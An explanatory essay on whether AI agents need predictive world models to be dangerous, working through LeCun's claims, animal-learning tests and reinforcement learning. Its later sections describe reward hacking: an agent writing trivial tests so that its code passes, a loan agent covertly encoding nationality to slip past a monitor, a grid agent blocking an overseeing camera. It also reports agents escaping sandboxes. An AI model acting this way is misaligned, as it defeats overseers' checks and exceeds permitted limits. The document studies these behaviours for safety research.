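# Does dangerous goal pursuit require a predictive world model?

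## The argument that AI without a world model cannot be dangerous

In artificial intelligence, a world model takes a state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. A chess player who thinks "if I take the pawn, her rook comes free" is using one. Most of the AI agents that companies now deploy have no component built for this purpose. They are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Other software lets the model issue commands to a computer, read the results and issue further commands. Researchers disagree about whether anything inside such an agent amounts to a world model, and about whether an agent without one could be dangerous. Some argue that an agent that cannot predict the consequences of its actions cannot pursue goals well enough to be a serious threat. Others argue that an agent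 can pursue a goal harmfully without such predictions, and that predicting badly makes it clumsier but still dangerous.

Yann LeCun has drawn two seemingly conflicting conclusions from the premise that today's AI agents cannot predict what their actions will lead to. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, spent twelve years at Meta and then founded AMI Labs, a company that develops world models. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost no agentic system can predict the outcome of its actions, and that acting in this way "might be dangerous". Six months later, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their limits, including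 a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. He also said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

### How far LeCun's calm rests on missing foresight

LeCun blamed the incidents on poor containment when he spoke to Forlini. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, but the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should keep a program from touching anything outside, were leaky and badly designed. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, had similarly told Stokel-Walker (2026) in July, in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked to do, and had cheated to do it. Neither explanation depends on the agents being unable to plan. LeCun's words therefore only partly support reading the October and April remarks together as a claim that there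 is nothing to fear because the agents cannot plan. If anything, both explanations presuppose some competence, since an agent that gets out of its sandbox and into another company's systems to complete its task has pursued that task competently.

At a panel in Seoul on October 12, LeCun gave both kinds of reasons. According to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), an account by the Chinese financial outlet 金融界, he blamed recent AI-related attacks on South Korean finance on companies' lack of security expertise and, again, on faulty sandboxes. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he also said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. In his view, AI mostly replays existing human knowledge outside mathematics and software, and it advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will appear overnight. His argument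 relies partly on AI's limited intelligence in general, rather than on a specific inability to predict.

In a debate with Adam Brown, a Google DeepMind physicist who takes the prospect of deceptive AI agents more seriously, LeCun argued that LLMs pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan, and that danger arises only once systems become autonomous, according to The Decoder's paraphrase. In an October 2024 interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, he had dismissed the existential threat as "complete B.S.", according to Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*, and had also said that LLMs lack planning, persistent memory, reasoning and a grasp of the physical world.

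LeCun seems to have two separate reasons not to be alarmed. He dismisses the risk of extinction from current models partly because they plan so poorly, and he dismisses the incidents because competent engineers could have prevented them. The April warning is compatible with both, since an agent can plan far too poorly to take over anything and still cause damage.

LeCun's proposed remedy makes safety depend on foresight. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" rather than through fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to adjust an LLM's behavior. The Decoder describes the idea as "objective-driven" AI, with hard-coded goals and guardrails, and in 金融界's account such a system would check an action against safety constraints before carrying it out. That check can be no better than the system's predictions.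 A robot cannot reject an action because it would scald a child unless it can predict that outcome. But if poor planning is also what keeps present models from being an existential threat, a working world model removes that protection, and safety then depends entirely on the guardrails. LeCun grants that building them is not simple, but he thinks engineering can solve the problem.

### The argument in premises

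Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, gives an early explicit version of the harmlessness argument in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest large model. He considers only harm that an intelligent entity decides to cause, which excludes the damage done by hurricanes and by people misusing a tool. He argues that such an entity has to devise a plan made up of subgoals. Before it moves from one subgoal to the next, it has to know that it has accomplished the first, which requires being able to tell what has become true. He claims that LLMs cannot tell what is true and concludes that they cannot be harmful.

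That last step is less convincing now than when Saba proposed it. A present-day agent can run a command and read the output to see whether the file exists or the login worked. This is often enough for it to move on to the next subgoal, whether or not machines can have beliefs. The agent checks the result after acting and doesn't need to predict it, so the step Saba relies on most is not really about foresight.

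A version built on foresight fits LeCun's remarks better:

1. Dangerous goal pursuit needs foresight: the agent must predict the consequences of possible actions before it acts, and the predictions must affect its choice.
2. Foresight needs a world model.
3. Current language-model agents lack a world model.
4. So current language-model agents are not dangerous in the way that matters.

This argument is a reconstruction, and LeCun's statements match some of its lines better than others. He comes closest to premise 1 in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by Gamble, an investor in LeCun's company, where he says that a system has to predict the consequences of its actions to act intelligently. In Seoul he extended this requirement from the physical to the digital world. He asked how anyone can make sure that a system without such prediction will act safely or accomplish its task, in remarks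 quoted by Nam (2026) in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. But that question is about whether anyone can guarantee the system's success, while premise 1 is about whether the system is able to succeed. An agent might accomplish its task nine times in ten without anyone being able to guarantee that it always will, and that may be often enough to do harm.

Premise 2 nearly follows from LeCun's definition of a world model as something that predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action. Anything with foresight must contain something that makes predictions. The open question is whether this must be a distinct predictor that the agent consults, or whether information spread through a network's trained weights is enough.

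On premise 3, LeCun told Gamble that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting consequences. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that in Seoul he contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do untrained. But he makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. This exception is a problem for the argument that such AI cannot be dangerous, because breaking into a computer system is largely a matter of code. AI's weakness at household chores may therefore do little to protect computer networks.

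The argument is valid only if its terms keep the same meaning throughout. If premise 2 is plausible only when "world model" covers information in the weights, and premise 3 only when it does not, the two premises cannot be combined to support the conclusion. "Dangerous" is also ambiguous. Premise 1 concerns the pursuit of goals, so the conclusion can cover only harm caused by pursuing goals, and the phrase "in the way that matters" implies that other harms matter less. The rest of this section examines premises 1 and 2 and the step to the conclusion, and discusses premise 3 only where the evidence bears on how language-model agents act.

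### The vocabulary of agents, on one household robot

Much of the evidence on premise 1 comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A household robot that has to carry a full cup of tea from the kitchen to the sofa can illustrate the field's basic terms.

The state, *s*, is the situation at a given moment, including where the robot stands, how full the cup is, and where the rug lies. The robot's cameras capture only part of the state, which researchers call the observation. An action, *a*, is something the robot can do in that state, such as crossing the rug or going around the table. The policy, π(*a* | *s*), is the rule that maps the state to the next action, or to a probability for each action. In modern systems it is usually a neural network. The transition function, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), gives the probability of each next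 state, *s′*, given the current state and action. It is a fact about the home, so the robot trips on the rug one time in ten whether or not anything in the robot represents this. Reward, *r*, is a number the designers attach to what happens, such as 10 for delivering the tea, −50 for a spill, and −2 for the extra time the longer route takes.

A world model in LeCun's sense is the agent's own estimate of the transition function, and it may leave out a lot of detail. In LeCun's example, one can predict that a pen balanced on a hand will fall when let go, but not in exactly which direction. AMI Labs therefore works on models that predict an abstract summary of the next state instead of every pixel.

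Now suppose that the robot spills the tea on one trip in ten over the rug and on one trip in a hundred around the table. A model-based agent has an estimate of these probabilities, and before it moves it works out what each route is worth on average:

- over the rug: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4
- around the table: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−50) − 2 = 7.4

It goes around. A model-free agent never estimates the probabilities. It tries both routes many times and keeps a running score *Q* for each, which it shifts a little toward the latest result:

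*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the total reward for the trip and α is a small number such as 0.05. After enough trips, including a fair number of spills, the scores hover around 4 and 7.4. This robot also goes around, because that option has the higher score, but nothing in it predicts a spill.

The two robots behave the same way until something in the home changes. Suppose the owner removes the rug, making the short route as safe as the long one. Once the model-based robot has the new spill probability, it redoes the sum, gets 9.4 for the short route, and takes that route on the next trip. The model-free robot keeps taking the long route. Even if someone made it try the short route again, it would need 17 trips in a row without a spill before its score for that route rose from 4 to above 7.4.

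Commercial robots often resemble the model-free robot in some ways, even when they learned by imitating people rather than from rewards. Gamble writes that the dominant approach in robotics maps observations directly to motor commands, and that a policy trained on one robot arm typically needs significant adaptation before it works on another. The same terms apply to language-model agents. The state includes the files and machines the agent can access, the observation is the text it has received so far, each action is a command or a message, and the policy is the language model together with the software around it.

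### Three kinds of harm

Premise 1 may be true of some harms and false of others, so it helps to keep three of them apart.

Accidents are the simplest case. The robot sets a plastic bowl on a hot stove and the kitchen burns. The robot failed to anticipate the fire, which neither its task nor its training favored. An agent doesn't need foresight to have accidents, and will presumably have more of them without it. LeCun's April warning makes most sense as a warning about accidents, and premise 1, even if true, is no reason to worry less about them.

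Harm can also come from competently pursuing a goal in familiar conditions. Suppose the designers reward clear floors, and over thousands of training runs in similar homes the robot learns to throw out anything left on them, including homework and passports. It also learns to open closed doors, because they got in its way during training. If the owner loses a passport, it is because the robot is good at what the designers actually rewarded. It is far from obvious that this requires any prediction at the moment of acting, since two running scores were enough in the tea example. If LeCun is right that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were doing exactly what people had asked of them, that incident is more like the discarded passport than the burning kitchen.

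Premise 1 is most plausible for an unprecedented plan that must work the first time. Suppose the robot sets out to disable, in one night and in every home, every means its manufacturer has of switching off the product line. No robot has practiced this, so there are no past rewards from which to build up a score. A failed first attempt would alert the manufacturer, so the robot could not learn from failure either. It is hard to see how it could choose its actions well without working out the consequences in advance. Many scenarios in which AI takes control away from humanity involve a plan of this kind, and LeCun's claim that models which cannot plan pose no existential threat applies most naturally to them.

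However, the line between an unprecedented plan and competent work in familiar conditions is blurry. A burglar who enters a house for the first time uses mostly practiced skills, and if one window is locked, he can try the next. The scope of premise 1 depends on how much of a dangerous plan would have to be new and how many of its steps would allow a second try.

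## What counts as having a world model

Researchers use "world model" in many ways, so its meaning can easily shift within the harmlessness argument. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) says that the term has covered video generators, learned simulators and models that jointly predict observations and actions, and that some would even say a policy implicitly contains a model of the world.

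Some of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish representing how things are from representing what an action would do to them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, defines world models as persistent, updatable internal representations of some set of entities. A robot with an accurate floor plan that marks the rug has a world model in this sense, even if nothing in it links crossing the rug to spilling the tea. LeCun's definition requires that link, and so does foresight.

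Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks models by the questions people can use them to answer. A look-up table contains only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows how the planets' positions change. Only a simulator can be used to work out what would happen to Earth's orbit if the sun were five percent heavier. An agent choosing between actions needs answers to such what-if questions, at least about its own actions.

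### Four senses, from strongest to weakest

In the strongest sense, an agent has a world model if it contains a predictor that it consults before acting, which is called an explicit world model. The standard example is MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games. Before each move, it uses a learned network to predict, in a compressed internal form, what would follow from various moves, and it compares many of these continuations before choosing. Dreamer also learns a predictor but uses it mainly to train its policy on predicted sequences of events. After training, the policy picks actions without predicting ahead, so Dreamer fits this sense less well than MuZero.

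A network with no separate predictor may also have internal prediction, meaning that its activations contain information about what its actions would lead to, and this information affects what it does. A chess network that plays without search would have internal prediction if its activations represented a move two turns ahead and altering that representation changed its current move.

A weaker requirement is that an outsider could recover the predictive information from the agent's behavior. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use "world model" for any approximation of the transition function with a known error bound, and they count an agent as having one if its policy determines that approximation. Suppose we can tell the tea-carrying robot what time penalty applies to the long route, and it always picks the route with the higher expected value.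 It switches to the short route when the penalty rises above 5.4. The long route is worth 9.4 before the penalty, so at the switch both routes must be worth 4. If *p* is the chance of a spill on the rug, then 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 4, which gives *p* = 0.1. An observer who knows the rewards and the risk on the long route can therefore work out the chance of a spill on the rug from the robot's choices.

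This model could be recovered even if the robot only had a table listing the right route for each penalty. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) reject behavior as the criterion for this reason. They point out that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table, and it seems unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

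In the weakest sense, a system has a world model if an observer can usefully attribute one to it. An engineer can predict a thermostat well by describing it as having a model of the room in which a low reading means the heating should come on, even if the device is just a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a circuit. Whether the "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) proves anything stronger about such devices is a separate question.

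### Decoding and intervention

To find internal prediction, researchers have to look inside the network. The usual method is to train a probe, a simple function that tries to read some fact about the world from the network's activations. Li and colleagues formalize the idea. Let *w* be the state of the home, α(*w*) the camera image of it, and *f*₁ the first part of the network, which turns the image into activations. The network contains a model of the home if a simple function *g*, often a linear one, satisfies

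*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

where φ(*w*) is a simplified description of the home, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. In practice the two sides only have to match approximately. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the position by itself, and its success would then say little about the network.

A probe can succeed even if the network has only passed on structure that was already in its data. For example, language models' activations contain a rough linear map of where places are on Earth, but so do simple statistics about which words appear near each other. Li and colleagues therefore call a model "learned" only if an equally simple function of the input could not produce it. They add a similar condition for the output, since a network trained to report the robot's position must represent it.

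The network may also contain the information without using it. To rule this out, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 experiment by Radford and others, who trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when the researchers fixed that neuron at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero.

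The sentiment neuron represents a state of the world, the reviewer's mood, rather than the result of an action. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the results of actions to future work. To test for foresight, researchers would have to find the activations that represent "crossing the rug will spill the tea", change them to represent a safe crossing, and see whether the robot then takes the short route. If it doesn't, the robot represented the prediction but didn't use it to choose a route.

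Even if an agent has a world model, the model may explain only part of its behavior. Li and colleagues note that a network trained on the board game Othello has an internal model of the board but also relies on brittle rules of thumb. They speculate that in general-purpose systems, researchers can at most hope to find "local" world models, which operate only for some kinds of input. This is relevant to the exception LeCun makes for coding. A language model could have a good internal model of what commands do to a file system and a poor one of what happens to a bowl on a stove, so whether an LLM has a world model may depend on the task.

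### Changing the maze

Intervention requires access to the network's internals, which outsiders often lack. Psychologists studying rats in the first half of the twentieth century had a similar problem, so they changed the animal's surroundings instead. They wanted to distinguish foresight from habit. A habit is a learned link between a situation and a response, strengthened by past rewards. It includes no information about what the response leads to, and as with the two tea robots, habit and foresight produce different behavior only when something changes.

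In 1930 Tolman and Honzik tested this with three paths of different lengths to a food box. The shortest and middle paths shared their last stretch, while the longest bypassed it. Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, reconstructed the procedure for simulated rats. On the first day, the rats came to prefer the shortest path. For the next 13 days, a barrier blocked the part that only the shortest path used, and over ten runs a day the rats learned to turn back and take the middle path. On day 15 the experimenters moved the barrier to the shared stretch, where it blocked both paths.

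A rat that had only formed habits should turn back from the barrier and take the middle path, because that response had always worked, whereas a rat that represented how the paths connect should skip the middle path and take the longest. Tolman and Honzik's rats tended to take the longest, and so did the simulated rats, which planned over a learned map of the maze. The first run with the new barrier is the clearest evidence, because by the second of the seven runs in Martinet and colleagues' test, an animal could have learned from its own mistake.

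Tolman's more famous experiment of 1946 is much weaker evidence. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths that fanned out from a central platform. Of the 53 rats included in the results, 19 chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, and nine chose the next most popular path. No rat had been down the preferred path before, so habit does not explain the preference. But a lamp stood behind the food during training and still shone during the test, so the rats could simply have headed for the light.

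The result has also replicated badly. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments, including the original, and found that animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, they preferred paths next to the one they had trained on. The lamp rarely explained what rats did in the later studies, although human participants who seemed to take the shortcut turned out to be following a visual cue. These results don't show that rats lack maps. Spiers and Gilbert (2015), in *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, acknowledge that the behavioral evidence is disputed but consider the neural evidence compelling, including cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. But those cells mostly show that the brain represents where the animal is, which isn't enough to pass the detour test.

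*Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* lists the requirements for a fair test of a new route. The animal has to take the route on its first try, and past rewards must not have taught it the response. It must also have no cue that it associates with the goal, and no way to get there just by tracking its own movements. The condition about past rewards is especially hard to meet with AI. A robot that trained in thousands of homes, some with rugs and some without, may cross a bare floor correctly on its first visit to a new home, but rewards from similar floors in training may have taught it to do so.

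More recently, *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) compared rats and people directly with learning algorithms. Nine rats navigated a maze with removable floor sections, and 18 people navigated a virtual version of it. Both groups went through 25 layouts, with ten trials on each. Simulated model-free agents often got stuck near their old route when a gap blocked it. Simulated model-based agents did best overall, but they also made some poor choices at first because they were planning with an outdated map. An agent can therefore have a world model and still fail a changed-world test because the model is wrong.

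The closest match to both species was an algorithm between these two, the successor representation. For each place *s*, it learns *M*(*s*, *s′*), how often the agent can expect to visit each other place *s′* from there, with later visits counting for less. It separately learns the reward *R*(*s′*) at each place, and multiplies the two to get the value of being at *s*:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s′*) *R*(*s′*)

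This algorithm was the best fit for 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. It makes predictions, but it never searches through possible routes step by step. People also showed some signs of planning like the model-based agents when a layout was new. So even in mammals, having a world model and acting from habit are not the only two options.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

Outcome devaluation changes how much the animal wants the result without changing the layout. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats learn that one lever produces grain pellets and another sugar pellets. The experimenters then let them eat one of the foods freely for an hour so that they no longer want it. Right afterwards, the rats can press either lever for ten minutes, but neither produces food.

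The test must withhold the food because a rat that still received pellets could find them unappealing and gradually stop pressing, which would be ordinary learning from experience. Without pellets, a rat can favor the correct lever only by combining what it learned earlier, that the other lever produces grain, with the fact that it no longer wants grain.

Rats often pass this test. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, all three groups of rats pressed less on the lever whose food they had just eaten, regardless of drug treatment. Researchers sometimes summarize the difference with an index, which *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* defines as presses on the valued lever minus presses on the devalued one, divided by total presses. A rat that pressed 60 times for the food it still wanted and 20 times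 for the other would score 0.5, and a rat that pressed both levers equally would score 0.

They can also fail. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which one group of rats was given lithium chloride, which makes them ill, to put them off sugar pellets. These rats came to eat far fewer pellets, yet when pressing the lever produced no food, they pressed it about as much as rats that had received harmless salt. They pressed less than the other group only when the lever produced pellets again.

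This is good evidence that habit controlled the lever pressing, but it doesn't show that the rats didn't know what the lever did. They may have had that knowledge without using it. Interventions on networks check for the same gap between having information and using it. Passing the test shows that information about the outcome guided the choice, which distinguishes internal prediction from habit, but it doesn't show whether the rat imagined the pellet before pressing.

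The two kinds of change can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. Suppose the tea robot works like the successor representation and has stored that the short route ends in a spill one time in ten. If the owner puts in a washable floor and sets the penalty for a spill to zero, the short route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the long one 0.99 × 10 − 2 = 7.9, so the robot switches to the short route on its next trip. If the owner removes the rug instead, the stored one-in-ten figure is out of date, and the robot has to relearn it from experience. A model-free robot would adapt slowly in both cases, while a model-based robot with an up-to-date map would adapt quickly in both.

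### What an agent without each kind could not do

An agent with no explicit predictor cannot compare imagined outcomes before acting, so it could not run the safety check LeCun wants. It would also have trouble with a complicated plan that has to work the first time, unless the network's internal computation could do the same job. But it could still be very good at whatever it had practiced, including harmful actions such as throwing out passports. If having a world model means having an explicit predictor, it is fairly plausible that most language-model agents lack one, although a language model can also write out what it expects a command to do before issuing it. Under this definition, the claim that danger requires a world model is much less plausible.

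An agent without internal prediction could not avoid a hazard that neither its training nor its current feedback had prepared it for, and it could not respond to a change in an outcome's value until it had met the outcome again. These limits would make it hard for the agent to plan a takeover. A well-practiced habit could still do harm, though, and the limits might make the harm last longer, as with the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. For example, if such an agent routinely deleted old files from a folder, it would keep deleting them after someone had started storing the only backups there.

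The absence of a recoverable model would be more reassuring. Richens and colleagues prove, under idealized conditions, that one can extract an approximate transition function from the policy of any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals. An agent without such a model could not be that broadly competent, although it might excel at goals it can reach in a single step, which they prove don't require one. It is hard to argue that an agent lacks a recoverable model if it already completes many different long tasks. The theorem also doesn't rule out that an agent without one could master a narrow harmful task and little else.

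Attributed models, the ones an observer ascribes to a system to describe its behavior, matter least. A thermostat works the same way whether or not anyone describes it as modeling the room. If no such description could fit an agent, its actions would have no regular relation to its surroundings, and it could do damage only by chance. Some such description fits any agent that can find and fix a bug.

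## How model-free learning produces behavior aimed at the future

The tea-carrying robot received its whole reward at the end of a trip and kept one score for each route. Most goals take several actions, and often only the last one brings a reward. A model-free agent can still learn the earlier actions by using its own scores in place of rewards it hasn't received yet.

### Four squares and a charger

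Suppose the robot reaches its charger through a corridor of four squares, too narrow to turn around in. Rolling forward from square 4 puts it on the charger and earns a reward of 10, while doing so from squares 1, 2 and 3 earns nothing. In square 1 the robot can instead pick up a sock, which earns 2 and ends the trip.

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state and updates it after every step:

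*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

This is the tea robot's update with one new term. The reward for a single step is *r*, and "max" picks the highest score among the actions available in the next state, *s′*. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The robot moves, sees where it is, and looks up the score, so it never predicts *s′*.

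Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every score for rolling forward start at 0. On the first trip, the steps out of squares 1, 2 and 3 change nothing, because they earn no reward and lead to squares whose scores are still 0. The step onto the charger raises the score in square 4 to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second trip, the robot moves from square 3 into a square that now has a score of 5, so the score in square 3 rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, even though that step earned nothing. Value spreads back by one more square on each trip:

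| Trips completed | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| 6 | 2.51 | 5.32 | 8.02 | 9.84 |
| Very many | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the early trips, the robot enters the corridor only because its designers make it try actions at random during training. After the sixth trip, rolling forward from square 1 has a score of 2.51, more than the 2 for the sock. From then on, the robot passes up an immediate reward for a larger one four steps away.

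In square 1, the robot only compares two scores, one for each action, and nothing in it represents the charger or even square 2. It still appears to be heading for its charger because training has given it scores that summarize what followed each action on earlier trips.

A score of 7.29 is in a sense a prediction, since it estimates how much reward will follow. But it contains no information about what will happen on the way, so the robot couldn't use it to check whether a sleeping dog is in the corridor. Anyone who counts such a score as foresight can keep premise 1 of the harmlessness argument, that dangerous goal pursuit needs foresight, but has to give up premise 2, because this kind of foresight doesn't need a world model.

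Some model-free methods, such as policy gradient methods, adjust the probabilities of actions directly and don't need the scores. After a trip that earned more than usual, they make all the actions on that trip more likely, including early ones that earned nothing by themselves. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models.

### Blocking the corridor

Now suppose training is over. The robot still updates its scores but no longer tries actions at random. Someone leaves a heavy box between squares 3 and 4. The robot bumps into it, and the owner carries the robot away, which ends the trip without a reward.

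The score in square 3 falls from 9 to 4.5. But the robot makes its choice in square 1, where rolling forward still has a score of 7.29, so it begins the next trip the same way. The first two failures don't change that score. The next five lower it to 6.38, 5.01, 3.65, 2.51 and 1.65. The robot picks up the sock only after this seventh failure. A model-based robot that registered the box at the first bump would have picked up the sock on its second trip.

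An agent can also combine the two kinds of learning. The Dyna agents that Sutton introduced in 1990 alternate between trial-and-error learning in the real world and in a learned model of it. After one bump, a Dyna robot can rehearse the blocked trip in its model until the score in square 1 falls, instead of failing six more times in the real world.

### The successor representation as an intermediate case

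The successor representation, the algorithm that best matched rats and people in a changing maze, stores more than Q-learning and less than a full model. *Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let *r* list the reward in each state, and let *T* contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the current policy. The value of the states is the reward now, plus the discounted reward one step later, and so on:

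*V* = *r* + γ*Tr* + γ²*T*²*r* + … = (*I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …) *r* = *Mr*

For a robot that always rolls forward from square 1, the expected visits in *M* for squares 1 to 4 are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. If the charging reward of 10 is on square 4, rolling forward has a value of 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, as in Q-learning.

The two methods behave differently when the charger breaks and stops giving any reward. The robot with the successor representation only has to replace the charger's reward of 10 with 0. The value of rolling forward from square 1 then becomes 0.729 × 0 = 0, so the robot picks up the sock on its next trip. The Q-learning robot would make nine unrewarded trips to the charger before picking up the sock.

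But *M* doesn't help when the box blocks the corridor, because it encodes the consequences of actions, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) explains. *M* still contains the 0.729, and if the robot updates *M* with the same α, it needs seven failures, just like the Q-learning robot.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* demonstrates this intermediate method in a simulation. An agent first wandered at random through a grid without rewards and learned *M*. The researchers then placed it directly on a rewarded square several times, so it never followed a path to the reward. On the first test, its values already favored the shortest path there. A simple model-free learner cannot do this because it has received no reward along that path.

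*A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) calls the successor representation a "precompiled" model under a given policy. An agent that uses it has some foresight without search, so the absence of search does not show that an agent lacks information about consequences.

### Effective strategies that the designers did not want

In the corridor, the designers wanted the robot to reach the charger. The same updates would work just as well with a reward that fails to capture what the designers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

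OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

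OpenAI doesn't name the learning algorithm, so the case doesn't prove that a model-free agent found the loop. But a model-free agent could find one like it. In the corridor example, an action that earned 2 at every step indefinitely would be worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …, or 20, twice as much as the charger. Q-learning would settle on that action after trying it often enough.

DeepMind (2020) points out that the reward for hitting targets changed the boat's optimal policy to going in circles. A boat with a perfect world model and the same reward would also have gone in circles, and it might have needed less practice to start doing so.

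### What happens when credit cannot flow back

Some reward hacks need a preparatory step that brings little or no reward itself but makes a high reward possible later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define multi-step reward hacking as a strategy that needs at least two steps to get the high reward, with no single step being enough. An agent can learn such a strategy if credit for the later reward passes back to the preparatory step, as it did from square 4 to square 1. The team tested what happens when credit can't pass back this way.

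Their method is called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The myopic part is that training judges each action only by the reward that comes with it. In the corridor this amounts to setting γ to 0, so the score for rolling forward from square 1 stays at 0 and the robot always picks up the sock. An overseer therefore adds a second reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes

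*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected value of all later rewards,

and MONA looks for the action that maximizes

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. An overseer who gives 5 points for entering the corridor gets the robot to its charger. The foresight now comes from the overseer, who has to judge the action by what they expect to follow and not by what actually followed.

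Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In each of the two language-model environments, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether credit flowed back from the second step to the first.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for code that sorts a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The agent earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but wrote better code. The researchers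 had prompted the model to be a "bad programmer" because it would otherwise have had little left to learn. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often such hacks arise in normal training.

The second environment was a loan office. The agent summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

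The ordinarily trained agent scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant, it described a thin margin between income and expenses as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same margin left very little disposable income. Across many applications, swapping the nationality sharply reduced the agent's score, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent stayed near 0.4, and the swap made little difference to its score.

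The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality and that this shaped which strategies it tried.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is closest to the corridor. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then get both boxes into the hole. When the researchers let credit flow back over more steps, the agent was more likely to block the camera. The fully myopic agent didn't learn to block it.

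### How much the MONA experiments say about prediction

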